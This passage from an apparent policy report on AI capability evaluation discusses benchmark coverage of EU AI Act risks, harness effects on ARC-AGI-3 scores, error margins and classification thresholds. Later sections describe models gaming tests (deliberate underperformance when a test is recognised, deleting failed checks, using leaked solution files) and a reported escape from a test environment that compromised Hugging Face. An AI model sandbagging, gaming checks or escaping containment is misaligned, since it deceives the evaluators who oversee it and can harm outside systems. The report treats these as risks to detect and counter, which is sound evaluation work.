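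A cognitive profile covers the propensities even less well. They include misalignment with human intentions or values, discriminatory bias, lawlessness, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems. The profile might provide some evidence about two others, the tendency to invent information and lack of reliability. A model that scores poorly on metacognition may be more likely to state falsehoods confidently, and one with a flat ability curve fails some easy items while solving hard ones. The profile does not cover the affordances and other factors at all, such as the number of users or the ease of removing a model's guardrails.

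Providers can't treat the Code's lists as complete either, because the Code describes them as non-exhaustive. The "relevant" versions of a model that the Code refers to can include ones with few or no safety mitigations. A regulator who profiles only the public chatbot may learn little about what someone could do with a less restricted version.

### What widely used benchmarks cover

A contractor might try to fill these gaps with well-known public benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how well that would work by comparing 194,955 benchmark questions with an earlier version of the Code's list, which had 13 capabilities and nine propensities.

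The questions came from six benchmarks: MMLU (academic and professional knowledge), BBQ (social bias), CommonsenseQA, Big Bench Hard, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Researchers with expertise in safety, ethics and regulation labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability and propensity they thought each one tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched the experts' most closely, so Prandi and colleagues used it to label the full set. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

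| Capability or propensity | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing several modalities | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 | 3.0% |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Using tools | 191 | 0.1% |
| Offensive cyber | 31 | 0.02% |
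| CBRN | 17 | 0.004% |
| Self-reasoning | 11 | 0.2% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The last column gives each of the six benchmarks equal weight, because MMLU alone supplies 59% of the questions. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

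Some of the large question counts overstate how well a risk is covered. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU and are ordinary factual questions, so a model that doesn't know the answer counts as hallucinating. The questions on multiple modalities mostly describe something visual in words. Humanity's Last Exam supplies nearly all the questions on the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, but Gemini probably gave most of the exam the same three labels, whatever the questions were about. It applied the harmful-use label to 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions, the hallucination label to the same number, and the reliability label to 1,855.

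Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the Code's four risks and calculated a coverage figure for each.

| Risk | Coverage | Main source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Hallucination and bias questions |
| CBRN | 1.7% | Questions on harmful tendencies and lawlessness |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Questions on lawlessness |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | Questions on misalignment, mostly from philosophy exams |

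They conclude from the first figure that developers are well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. The figure does not show that the benchmarks cover manipulation well. Only 642 questions concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and a factual error such as a wrong date is not manipulation. The figure also adds up the labels, so it counts some questions more than once. The loss-of-control figure overstates coverage too, because only 31 of its 844 labels remain when the misalignment questions are removed.

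The empty categories are believable, because a general knowledge exam is unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The validation does little to confirm them, though. Its sample of 597 questions probably contained no examples of the rarest categories, so it could not show whether Gemini would recognise one.

The choice of benchmarks limits the conclusion more seriously. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks. They also left out SecureBio's tests, although their survey found that both OpenAI and Anthropic used them. They acknowledge that developers also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations. Their study is good evidence that six popular benchmarks cannot show compliance with the Code, but it does not show that nobody tests for the missing capabilities.

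This affects capability profiles because ADeLe also takes its items from public benchmarks. Better demand ratings can show what those items measure, but they can't extend a profile to capabilities that none of the items test.

### Measuring tendencies as well as abilities

Burnell and colleagues exclude propensities from their cognitive framework but call them critical for decisions about deployment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that regulators could add scales for propensities to ADeLe. However, an ordinary ability scale would not work for many propensities, because more ability is never a disadvantage on a task, while a system can have too much or too little of a propensity.

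Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each item a lower and an upper limit. They offer a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. For a tendency t, a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the chance of success is

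P = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − t)))

The first fraction falls when the tendency is too low, and the second when it is too high. The number a sets how sharply they fall, and A scales the result so the chance of success reaches 100% in the middle of the band. In the gambling example, the limits are −3 and 1, where positive numbers mean more aversion to risk. The basic slope is 1, which the method raises to 1.65 for a band of this width. The results are as follows.

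| Risk aversion | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 4% |

The formula becomes an ordinary ability curve if there is no upper limit, and a curve that only falls if there is no lower limit. A falling curve would suit some of the Code's propensities, such as collusion with other AI systems, because a model cannot collude too little.

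Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested models from six families after pushing their tendencies in either direction. They used easy multiple-choice questions so that wrong answers would mostly reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Tendencies estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. This is good evidence that a tendency can have its own entry in a profile.

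The study does not yet provide evidence about the propensities that most concern regulators. It covered preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and willingness to answer a question without knowing the answer. Only the last is close to an item on the Code's list. Power-seeking and collusion are much harder to provoke in a short quiz, and a model might behave differently if it recognised the quiz as a test.

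Capability scores could also be too low because a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, which the Code includes in its definition of deception. This dangerous propensity would make the model's profile look reassuring. An evaluator can look for suspicious patterns, such as failures on easy items alongside success on similar but harder ones, but a model that deliberately failed only the hardest items would be difficult to distinguish from a weaker one.

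### Long tasks, tools and specialist knowledge

ADeLe tests models on separate questions, but a serious cyberattack or laboratory project involves many connected steps. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the project 12% of the time, while a model at 99% will complete it 82% of the time. The two models would look similar on most benchmarks. In practice, a model may also notice and correct its mistakes, which would greatly help the weaker one, but separate questions don't measure that either.

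Tools widen the gap, because a model that cannot do a long calculation may be able to write a program that does it. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system. They also say that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will actually do, which must also be true for tasks that a regulator hopes to prevent.

ADeLe's broad areas of knowledge can hide narrow expertise. Its natural sciences scale might give two models the same score of 4.3 even if one is much better at astronomy and the other at virology. The scale for applied sciences has the same problem. An official concerned about biology needs a score for the relevant branch of biology, based on test items chosen by specialists. A text-only profile also can't show whether a model can interpret a photograph of equipment or talk someone through a procedure by voice.

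Hazardous projects may well need the highest levels of expertise, where ADeLe's scores are least trustworthy. If specialists rate a task at 5+, the comparison can rule out a weak model but can't show how close a leading model is to succeeding. The regulator would have to go straight to specialised tests.

### Whether a general score gives warning

A general score would be a useful warning if dangerous capabilities rose in step with it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, is a recent case in which they apparently did not. In May 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described it as near trend on a general capability index. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute found that it was well above trend on cyber tasks, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

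The two trends use different units, so the gap between the results cannot be measured exactly. A near-trend score for a leading model is still very high, and any sensible threshold would have triggered cyber testing of Mythos Preview. A regulator could therefore have learned from the general index that the model needed tests, but not that its cyber results would be unusual. An official who saved money by testing only models above trend on the index would have missed Mythos Preview.

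A detailed profile might have given a better warning than the index if the cyber results came from an improvement in, say, planning. But the results might equally have come from specialised training that would barely show up in a cognitive profile.

Wider evidence is limited. Prandi and colleagues cite research finding that general capability and scale often explain high scores on safety benchmarks. This suggests that capability and safety scores are related, but also that a better "safety" score may only show that a model is more capable. There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares models' cognitive profiles with their results on specialised biology, cyber and autonomy tests. Such a study would need to run both sets of tests on the same versions of perhaps 20 or 30 models, under the same conditions, and should report the exceptions as well as the average correlation. Until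 then, the argument for using profiles as a warning system is plausible but has little direct evidence to support it.

### What specialised tests can add

In the Joint Research Centre study *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier may still be dangerous because of its tendencies, its users or the setting it works in. The study used the third draft of the Code and described the tests available in mid-2025. It does not represent the Commission's position.

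| Risk | Examples of tests | State of the field in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Meta's CyberSecEval, which includes autonomous attacks and misuse of code tools | Fairly mature |
| CBRN | Tests of whether models, including versions without guardrails, could assist weapons development | Several efforts under way |
| Harmful manipulation | MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money | Early |
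| Loss of control | METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time | Early |

Even the specialised tests can fail to measure the risk they are meant to cover. MakeMePay measures how well a system persuades another AI, which may be easier or harder to persuade than a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how much work a system can do alone, but a system that scores highly may have no tendency to resist control. Vanschoren warns that language models wrote the items in many safety datasets, which can make the results unreliable.

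Vanschoren proposes two stages. In the first, every general-purpose model takes a fairly cheap set of capability tests, along with short tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score below a threshold and show no warning signs would normally need no further testing, unless they are meant for a sensitive field. The rest take more rigorous tests for specific risks. This would save small developers a good deal of money.

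The proposal's first stage has direct checks for two of the Code's risks but none for cyber offence or CBRN. A model with mediocre general scores could therefore pass despite strong cyber skills acquired through extra training. A regulator could fix this by adding a short set of questions for each missing risk.

The Code calls for more than benchmarks. The methods listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu include adversarial testing, simulations, studies of how much a model helps people perform a task, proxy evaluations where the real material is restricted, and open-ended testing for abilities that nobody predicted. These methods can produce evidence about people, tools and long tasks that question-and-answer tests do not provide.

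### A first screen or a distraction

The main reasons to start with a profile are its low cost and breadth. An evaluator can run the battery automatically on many models, without hazardous materials or security-cleared staff. If a new danger emerges, specialists can rate its demands and compare them with existing profiles before anyone has built a test for it. A profile can also help explain a poor result on a specialised test. If it suggests that a model failed because it lacks knowledge, for example, the evaluator can repeat the test with a search tool.

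Someone who considers profiles a distraction would reply that a regulator worried about cyberattacks should test directly whether a model can carry them out. A profile adds inferences between the test results and the danger, and each can be wrong. The demand ratings may be inaccurate, the model may use tools that the battery didn't allow, or a narrow skill may not appear on any scale. Running the battery takes few resources, but interpreting the results takes time from the few experts who could be designing direct tests. A provider might also present a detailed profile as a safety assessment and hope nobody notices what it leaves out.

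The second position is more persuasive for leading models. Their profiles will nearly always indicate that they need specialised tests, so screening them first saves little testing, and the screen is least precise at the levels that matter. A regulator should therefore require direct tests of these models on all four of the Code's specified risks, whatever the profile shows. Profiles are more useful for the many more models below the frontier, where nobody has the resources to test everything and an unexpected strength might otherwise go unnoticed.

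Regulators should use a profile only to add tests to the list. A high score in planning is a good reason to test for autonomy sooner, but a low one is not a good reason to cancel the test, since a better harness or a few more weeks of training could change the result. If a provider wants to skip a specialised test, the regulator should ask for direct evidence about the risk that test covers, from the most capable and least restricted version of the model.

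## Making scores comparable between systems and testers

How a regulator runs a test can affect the score more than which model is being tested. On the same day in September 2026, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on a benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### How much a harness can change a score

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games in which players must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so that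 Astra could reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

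TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Standard results also vary with effort in ways an official could not have predicted. Low effort scored half as much as no effort, and maximum effort cost about half as much as no effort.

OpenAI had already described a similar effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With its reasoning retained and the history condensed instead, the model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest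 in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed the same kind of effect.

Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%. TNW, which admits making the same mistake, notes that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

### One standard harness or each developer's best

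A standard harness gives every model the same help, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. But the same harness can still favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as they work, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than it lowers a rival's.

A developer's own harness is closer to what customers use, and its scores are usually closer to what the model can do. But a developer who wants a low score can submit a poor harness, and even a good one adds the developer's engineering to the score. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for that engineering to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone gave them a calculator. They still expect that separating a model from the system's other components will become impractical, partly because developers often don't disclose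 how their systems work.

Whether all models should generate their answers under the same conditions depends on what the regulator wants to know, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the UK and the US. The Network says evaluators should always score every model's answers the same way. But the conditions for generating answers can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because evaluators learn little about a model's ability from a prompt that doesn't suit it.

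A regulator should require one run with the standard harness and one with the developer's own, and compare models only on scores from the same kind of run. If one model leads in both, the harness probably doesn't explain its lead. If the order changes, the regulator should report that and investigate which feature caused it, for example by adding the developer's features to the standard harness one at a time. When the concern is that a model might be dangerous, the regulator should use the higher score, since a harness that works for the developer could work for someone else.

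### A protocol that a regulator could impose

Regulators can base a test protocol on existing guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's July 2026 document builds on that draft and gives more detail on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Both are voluntary, and the Network's guidance does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. A regulator could turn their advice and that in the Joint Research Centre's studies into conditions like these.

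| Clause | What it should specify | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Exact model version, the company serving it, and whether safeguards are on | Two companies can serve the same model with different capabilities |
| Harness and tools | A standard harness for all models, and a second run in the developer's own | Either run alone can mislead |
| Prompt format | Identical prompts in the standard run, and a record of every change in the other | Wording can help one model and confuse another |
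| Attempts | How many per item, and how they combine into a score | The same answers can produce very different percentages |
| Compute budget | Reasoning effort, a limit on output and a limit on spending | A model with more time or money may do better |
| Private items | Items that neither the developer nor the model has seen | Familiar items inflate scores |
| Independent checking | Someone outside the company who repeats part of the test and reads the logs | The company has an interest in the result |

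The way a model is served can lower its score. A company that serves a model may store its weights less precisely to save money, a technique called quantisation, or limit how much text it can process at once. Faulty software can also weaken a model without anyone noticing. The Network therefore recommends running a small trial and comparing the result with published scores. If the result is much lower than the developer's own figure, the regulator should find out why before paying for the full test.

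Evaluators need a separate set of items for tuning prompts. An evaluator who tries 50 prompts and reports the best score has partly fitted the prompt to the test. The Network calls failure to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the rest and using the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. If a regulator has paid for 100 private items, this split would waste most of them, since only 20 to 30 would count towards the final score. It would be better to tune on public items with similar demand levels and save all the private ones for the final run.

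The compute budget is hard to equalise because models and harnesses use it differently. In the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, so it could have done more work there under the same token limit. A regulator could set a spending limit and ask for results at two or three budgets below it. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, the test has not measured the most the model can do.

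Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive for routine use if it costs more than $1,000 to run on a comparable model or takes one skilled person more than three days. Every Astra run in the table cost at least $17,000. They propose running a fixed subset, such as 50 of the 500 tasks in a coding benchmark. This is reasonable for a first check, but the result is much less precise.

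The regulator should write down the protocol, including the planned analysis, before the test begins. The Network considers this step, known as preregistration, good practice for AI evaluations. If a provider contests the result, the regulator can also use the protocol to show that it didn't choose the settings after seeing the scores. The final file should contain the model's inputs and outputs, the grader's decisions, the settings and the exact version of the code, because an average would be difficult to defend without these records.

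### Counting attempts

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and the evaluator lets it try five times.

| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over the attempts | 30% |
| At least one correct answer | 83% |
| At least three correct answers | 16% |
| Five correct answers | 0.2% |

All four rules are legitimate. The average describes ordinary use, the second suits misuse risks, and the last suits tasks where a single error would be serious. A provider could choose whichever rule makes its model look best, or least capable, so the protocol has to set the rule in advance.

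Reliability over many attempts is also difficult to estimate from a few. A model that succeeds 95% of the time will pass all ten trials in about 60% of ten-trial tests, and an evaluator might conclude that it never fails. But it has only about a 5% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), simple estimates from ten trials per task misjudged repeated success over 60 attempts by an average of 12 percentage points. A statistical model that pooled information across tasks reduced the error to about five points.

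The simple method did better on two of the paper's datasets when the claim covered no more attempts than there were trials. A regulator without a statistician can therefore ask a provider for at least as many trials as the claim has attempts, such as at least 20 trials for a claim about 20 attempts.

### Error margins

Even a perfectly fair test has a margin of error, because another set of items would give a slightly different score. For a score p on n items, with one attempt at each, the usual 95% margin is

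margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 items and a score of 50%, the margin is ±9.8 percentage points. The true figure could easily be 42% or 58%.

An evaluator can convert that margin to ability levels by dividing it by the steepness of the model's curve. A logistic curve with slope k falls by k/4 per level at its midpoint. If k is 1.5, the curve falls 37.5 points per level, so the margin is 9.8 / 37.5, or about 0.26 of a level. A model with a reported ability of 4.0 could then have a true ability anywhere from about 3.7 to 4.3. For a flatter curve, with k at 0.5, the margin is almost 0.8 of a level. These figures treat the slope as known, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

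The margin of error is wider for the difference between two models' scores than for a single score. If each model is tested on a different set of 100 items and scores near 50%, the margin for the difference is about ±14 points, or 0.37 of a level at a slope of 1.5. Testing both models on the same items usually narrows it, because a hard item then tends to lower both scores. Apart from that, the main way to narrow the margin is to add items, and halving it requires four times as many.

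Repeating the same items helps only up to a point. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduced a second NIST report in February 2026, explains why by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger population of similar questions. For a model with an 80% chance of success on half of 100 items and a 20% chance on the other half, the margins are as follows.

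| What the score describes | One attempt per item | Ten attempts per item |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 items | ±7.8 points | ±2.5 points |
| Similar items in general | ±9.8 points | ±6.4 points |

Ten attempts almost eliminate the luck in the model's answers, but they can't correct for an unusually easy or hard choice of questions. A regulator nearly always needs the second row, because a claim about capability covers more than the questions in the test. A provider who quotes ±2.5 points for such a claim is using the wrong margin. NIST found that some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

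NIST also applied a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, to results from 22 leading models. Like item response theory, it estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. The margins of error were narrower, but the method depends on more assumptions about the data. It can also reveal inconsistency that an average doesn't show. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument was logically valid, but their answers to the same question varied more on the logic questions. An official who wants to know whether a model is reliable would learn more from that difference than from the average score.

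None of these margins accounts for mistakes in the design of the test. Astra's two best scores were 37 points apart, and running the Standard harness on thousands more games would not have closed the gap.

### Comparing models with people

A human baseline raises the same questions about conditions, and also the question of which people to test. Burden and colleagues note that a group with scientific training will do much better on complex scientific reasoning than a cross-section of the public, so the choice of group can decide whether a model appears above or below human level. They recommend screening participants for education or technical background, dividing them into subgroups where they vary a lot, and recording enough about them to adjust the baseline later. If two studies use different groups, including some of the same test items in both can help put the results on one scale.

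ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the definition of a human baseline matters. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and says humans can solve all the games. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. Both can be true, because a game counts as solvable even if some testers struggled with it, and their results lower the average.

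ARC Prize's human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it excludes everyone who gave up. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs. The human participants had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize rightly treats that result as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

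#### Abilities that few people have

Human norms become impractical for the highest demand levels. If a proportion p of people can solve an item, the chance that n randomly chosen people all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. At that session fee, a regulator would need roughly the following to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

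| People who can solve the item | People to test | Session fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | $3,450 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $34,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $345,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $34.5 million |

Each person could attempt several items in a session, which would spread the cost across them. But one success is too few for a good estimate. If one person in 3,000 solves an item, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 540 to about 1 in 120,000.

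Burden and colleagues think dozens of responses per item would be enough where 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 people succeed. For a single item, this seems optimistic at 1 in 100, since 50 people would have only a 40% chance of producing even one success. It is more realistic if the evaluator combines many items at the same level.

For the higher levels, Burden and colleagues propose three workarounds:

- Test people on items of medium difficulty, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the harder items.
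- Use a language model to identify the hardest items, and give a few of them to human experts.
- Recruit people who are likely to succeed, such as specialists in the field.

The first method, extrapolating from lower levels, costs the least, but small errors in the data grow quickly. Suppose half of the participants succeed at level 1 and 10% at level 2. A logistic curve through those points predicts that about 1 in 730 would succeed at level 4. If 15% had succeeded at level 2, the prediction would be about 1 in 180, roughly four times as high.

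The other two workarounds can confirm that someone can solve an item, but not how rare that ability is. A regulator should therefore label the top of a human scale as an estimate. It should also check which scale the evaluator used, because levels can differ between scales. In an example from Burden and colleagues, about 1 in 1,000 people can reach level 3, whereas the ADeLe rule of thumb puts that proportion at level 4.

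How hard a question is for people may not be the best guide to how hard it is for models. For one set of expert science questions, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. Either the labels were inaccurate or different questions are hard for people and for models. This is another reason not to pay for human norms when the comparison is with the most advanced models.

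### When a low score is deliberate

Developers usually want high scores, but a provider that hopes to avoid extra legal duties may want a low one. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways to get it. The provider could train the model to do worse, either generally or on the benchmark that would lower its overall result the most, or it could leave the model unchanged and elicit its capabilities poorly.

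Their countermeasures are sensible, but some would work better than others. They would ban providers from training on test items to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. They would also specify the test procedure in detail. This leaves little room for weak elicitation on question-and-answer benchmarks, but more on agent tests, where a model uses tools over many steps. Finally, they expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers may avoid a model with low scores.

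Reputation is probably the weakest of these protections. A provider could advertise the score from its own harness and send the regulator the score from a plain one. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% and 38.3% were both honest results on the same games. The protocol should therefore require providers to disclose every result they have for the same benchmark, including internal ones, along with the harness and settings used for each.

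Hobbhahn and colleagues say the regulator's result should take precedence if it is substantially better than the provider's and was obtained with the methods the provider claims to have used. This rule is good but too narrow, because a better result from a different, properly documented method also shows that the model has the ability. The protocol should count that result too, provided that the improvement is larger than the margin of error and the model didn't cheat. A lower result from the regulator shows much less, since the regulator may have been worse at elicitation.

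Burden and colleagues propose running tests in controlled environments with restricted access and including altered versions of the items, with different wording, different formatting or added noise. Altered items mainly show whether a model is robust. They might also expose a model that a developer has trained to fail particular questions, if it answers the reworded versions correctly.

A model that recognises a test may also change its behaviour without any instruction from its developer. Some models write in their visible reasoning that they think they are being evaluated, and the Network wants evaluators to report this and discuss how it affects the result. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. Evaluators can instead make some items resemble ordinary requests and compare the results with those on items that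 look like an exam. A large gap would justify further investigation, although it would not prove that the model had underperformed on purpose.

A model can also score too high by finding a shortcut. The Network's examples include searching for the answers online, finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment, and removing a check that the model's program had failed. Evaluators should turn off internet access unless the task needs it, isolate the environment, and read a sample of the logs. Isolation also protects outsiders. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

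### Who should run the tests

Provider-run tests are cheap and quick, and the provider knows how to get the best performance from its model. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator specify exact settings so that the results are comparable. For most question-and-answer benchmarks, the prompt would contain no worked examples, the model would write out its reasoning before answering, the level of randomness would be fixed, and the score would be the average of three complete runs. Agents would get the same basic tools for running commands, writing programs and editing code. The regulator could supply these settings and tools as ready-made code in Inspect, an open-source testing framework, so that providers make fewer decisions.

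Providers need the test items to test their own models, so public code does not solve contamination. Burden and colleagues want test data to be public for reproducibility, but also call for restricted access to prevent manipulation. A regulator can do both by publishing one set of items for providers to run and keeping a second set to itself.

NIST has begun to build a service of the second kind. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, in which developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data. NIST applies the same criteria to every model. The first tests cover models that interpret images and text in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, so they cannot replace a capability profile. PYMNTS reports that NIST warned against using the early results to predict performance in all real-world applications, and said that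 publishing them is not government approval.

For most models, a regulator can accept the provider's full results if it receives the model's answer to every item and repeats a random sample under its own control. With a sample of 100 items, the regulator would usually detect a score understated by 15 points but often miss one understated by five. When the decision depends on a smaller difference, or the provider has a strong reason to prefer one result, the regulator or an independent expert should run the whole test on the private items. The regulator should still let the provider propose a harness and comment on the settings beforehand, since the provider will otherwise object later that the test was unfair to its model.

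## Turning a profile into a regulatory classification

Classifying a model from its profile requires deciding how to combine the entries and where to set the thresholds. Three of the studies that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 propose ways to use a profile to decide whether a model is general-purpose, whether it has high-impact capabilities, and whether a modified model has become a new one. The studies don't bind the Commission, and they leave the thresholds to the authorities.

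### Deciding whether a model is general-purpose

Burden and colleagues set out a protocol with four steps:

1. Specify the exact model, the kinds of input and output it handles, and any tools it may use.
2. Exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether as text, speech or worked examples.
3. Test the model in four domains and find the demand level at which it succeeds half the time in each. The domains are attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.
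4. Combine the four scores into one measure of generality.

The second step should settle many easy cases, such as software that only transcribes speech. The fourth step leaves the most discretion. A regulator could use one of three kinds of average, or count the domains in which the model reaches a threshold. If a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 2 against a threshold of 4, its classification depends on which method the regulator chooses.

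| Rule | Calculation | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (5 + 5 + 5 + 2) / 4 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | (5 × 5 × 5 × 2)^(1/4) | 3.98 | No, narrowly |
| Harmonic mean | 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/2) | 3.64 | No |
| At least three domains | 3 of 4 reach 4 | Pass | Yes |
| All four domains | 3 of 4 reach 4 | Fail | No |

Burden and colleagues calculated the three averages for 15 language models and found that no model's averages differed by more than 0.14. They therefore consider the arithmetic mean, the simplest of the three, a reasonable choice. It works for ordinary chatbots, whose status nobody disputes. Disputes are more likely over models trained heavily for one kind of work. Their profiles may well look like 5, 5, 5 and 2, which would make the averages differ more.

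The averages also make it easier for a provider to escape the Act on purpose. If a model scores 5 in all four domains and its provider lowers one score to 0.5, the arithmetic mean falls to 3.88 and the geometric mean to 2.81, so the Act would not cover the model under either average. It would still cover the model under a rule that requires a high enough score in three of the four domains, which Burden and colleagues suggest as one possible approach. That rule is also closest to the Act's wording about a "wide range" of tasks, and is probably the best of the five.

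A regulator also has to decide what counts as one domain. ADeLe gives two scores for reasoning and two for comprehension and expression, so the four domains produce six scores. If the model's weak domain is reasoning and both of its scores are 2, the average of all six is 4.0. If the weak domain is attention, which has only one score, the average is 4.5. Averaging each pair of scores first would give every domain equal weight.

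### A threshold that GPT-4o fails

The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of average. These are some of the arithmetic means that Burden and colleagues report.

| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 4.13 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 |

Burden and colleagues write that a threshold of 4.0 seems to capture the models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, and they name GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their table, and its geometric and harmonic means are lower still. A regulator who adopted the 4.0 threshold would therefore exclude GPT-4o, which would pass at 3.75, the next threshold down in their analysis.

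The ranking of the models is also odd. DeepSeek's distilled model has 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but scores higher than GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion. This is probably because DeepSeek trained the small model to imitate a reasoning model, and none of the four domains tests knowledge, which depends mostly on a model's size. The measure therefore rewards depth of reasoning more than breadth. At a threshold of 4.0, the small model would be classified as general-purpose and Llama-3.1-405B would not, which would be hard to defend. Adding a knowledge domain would help.

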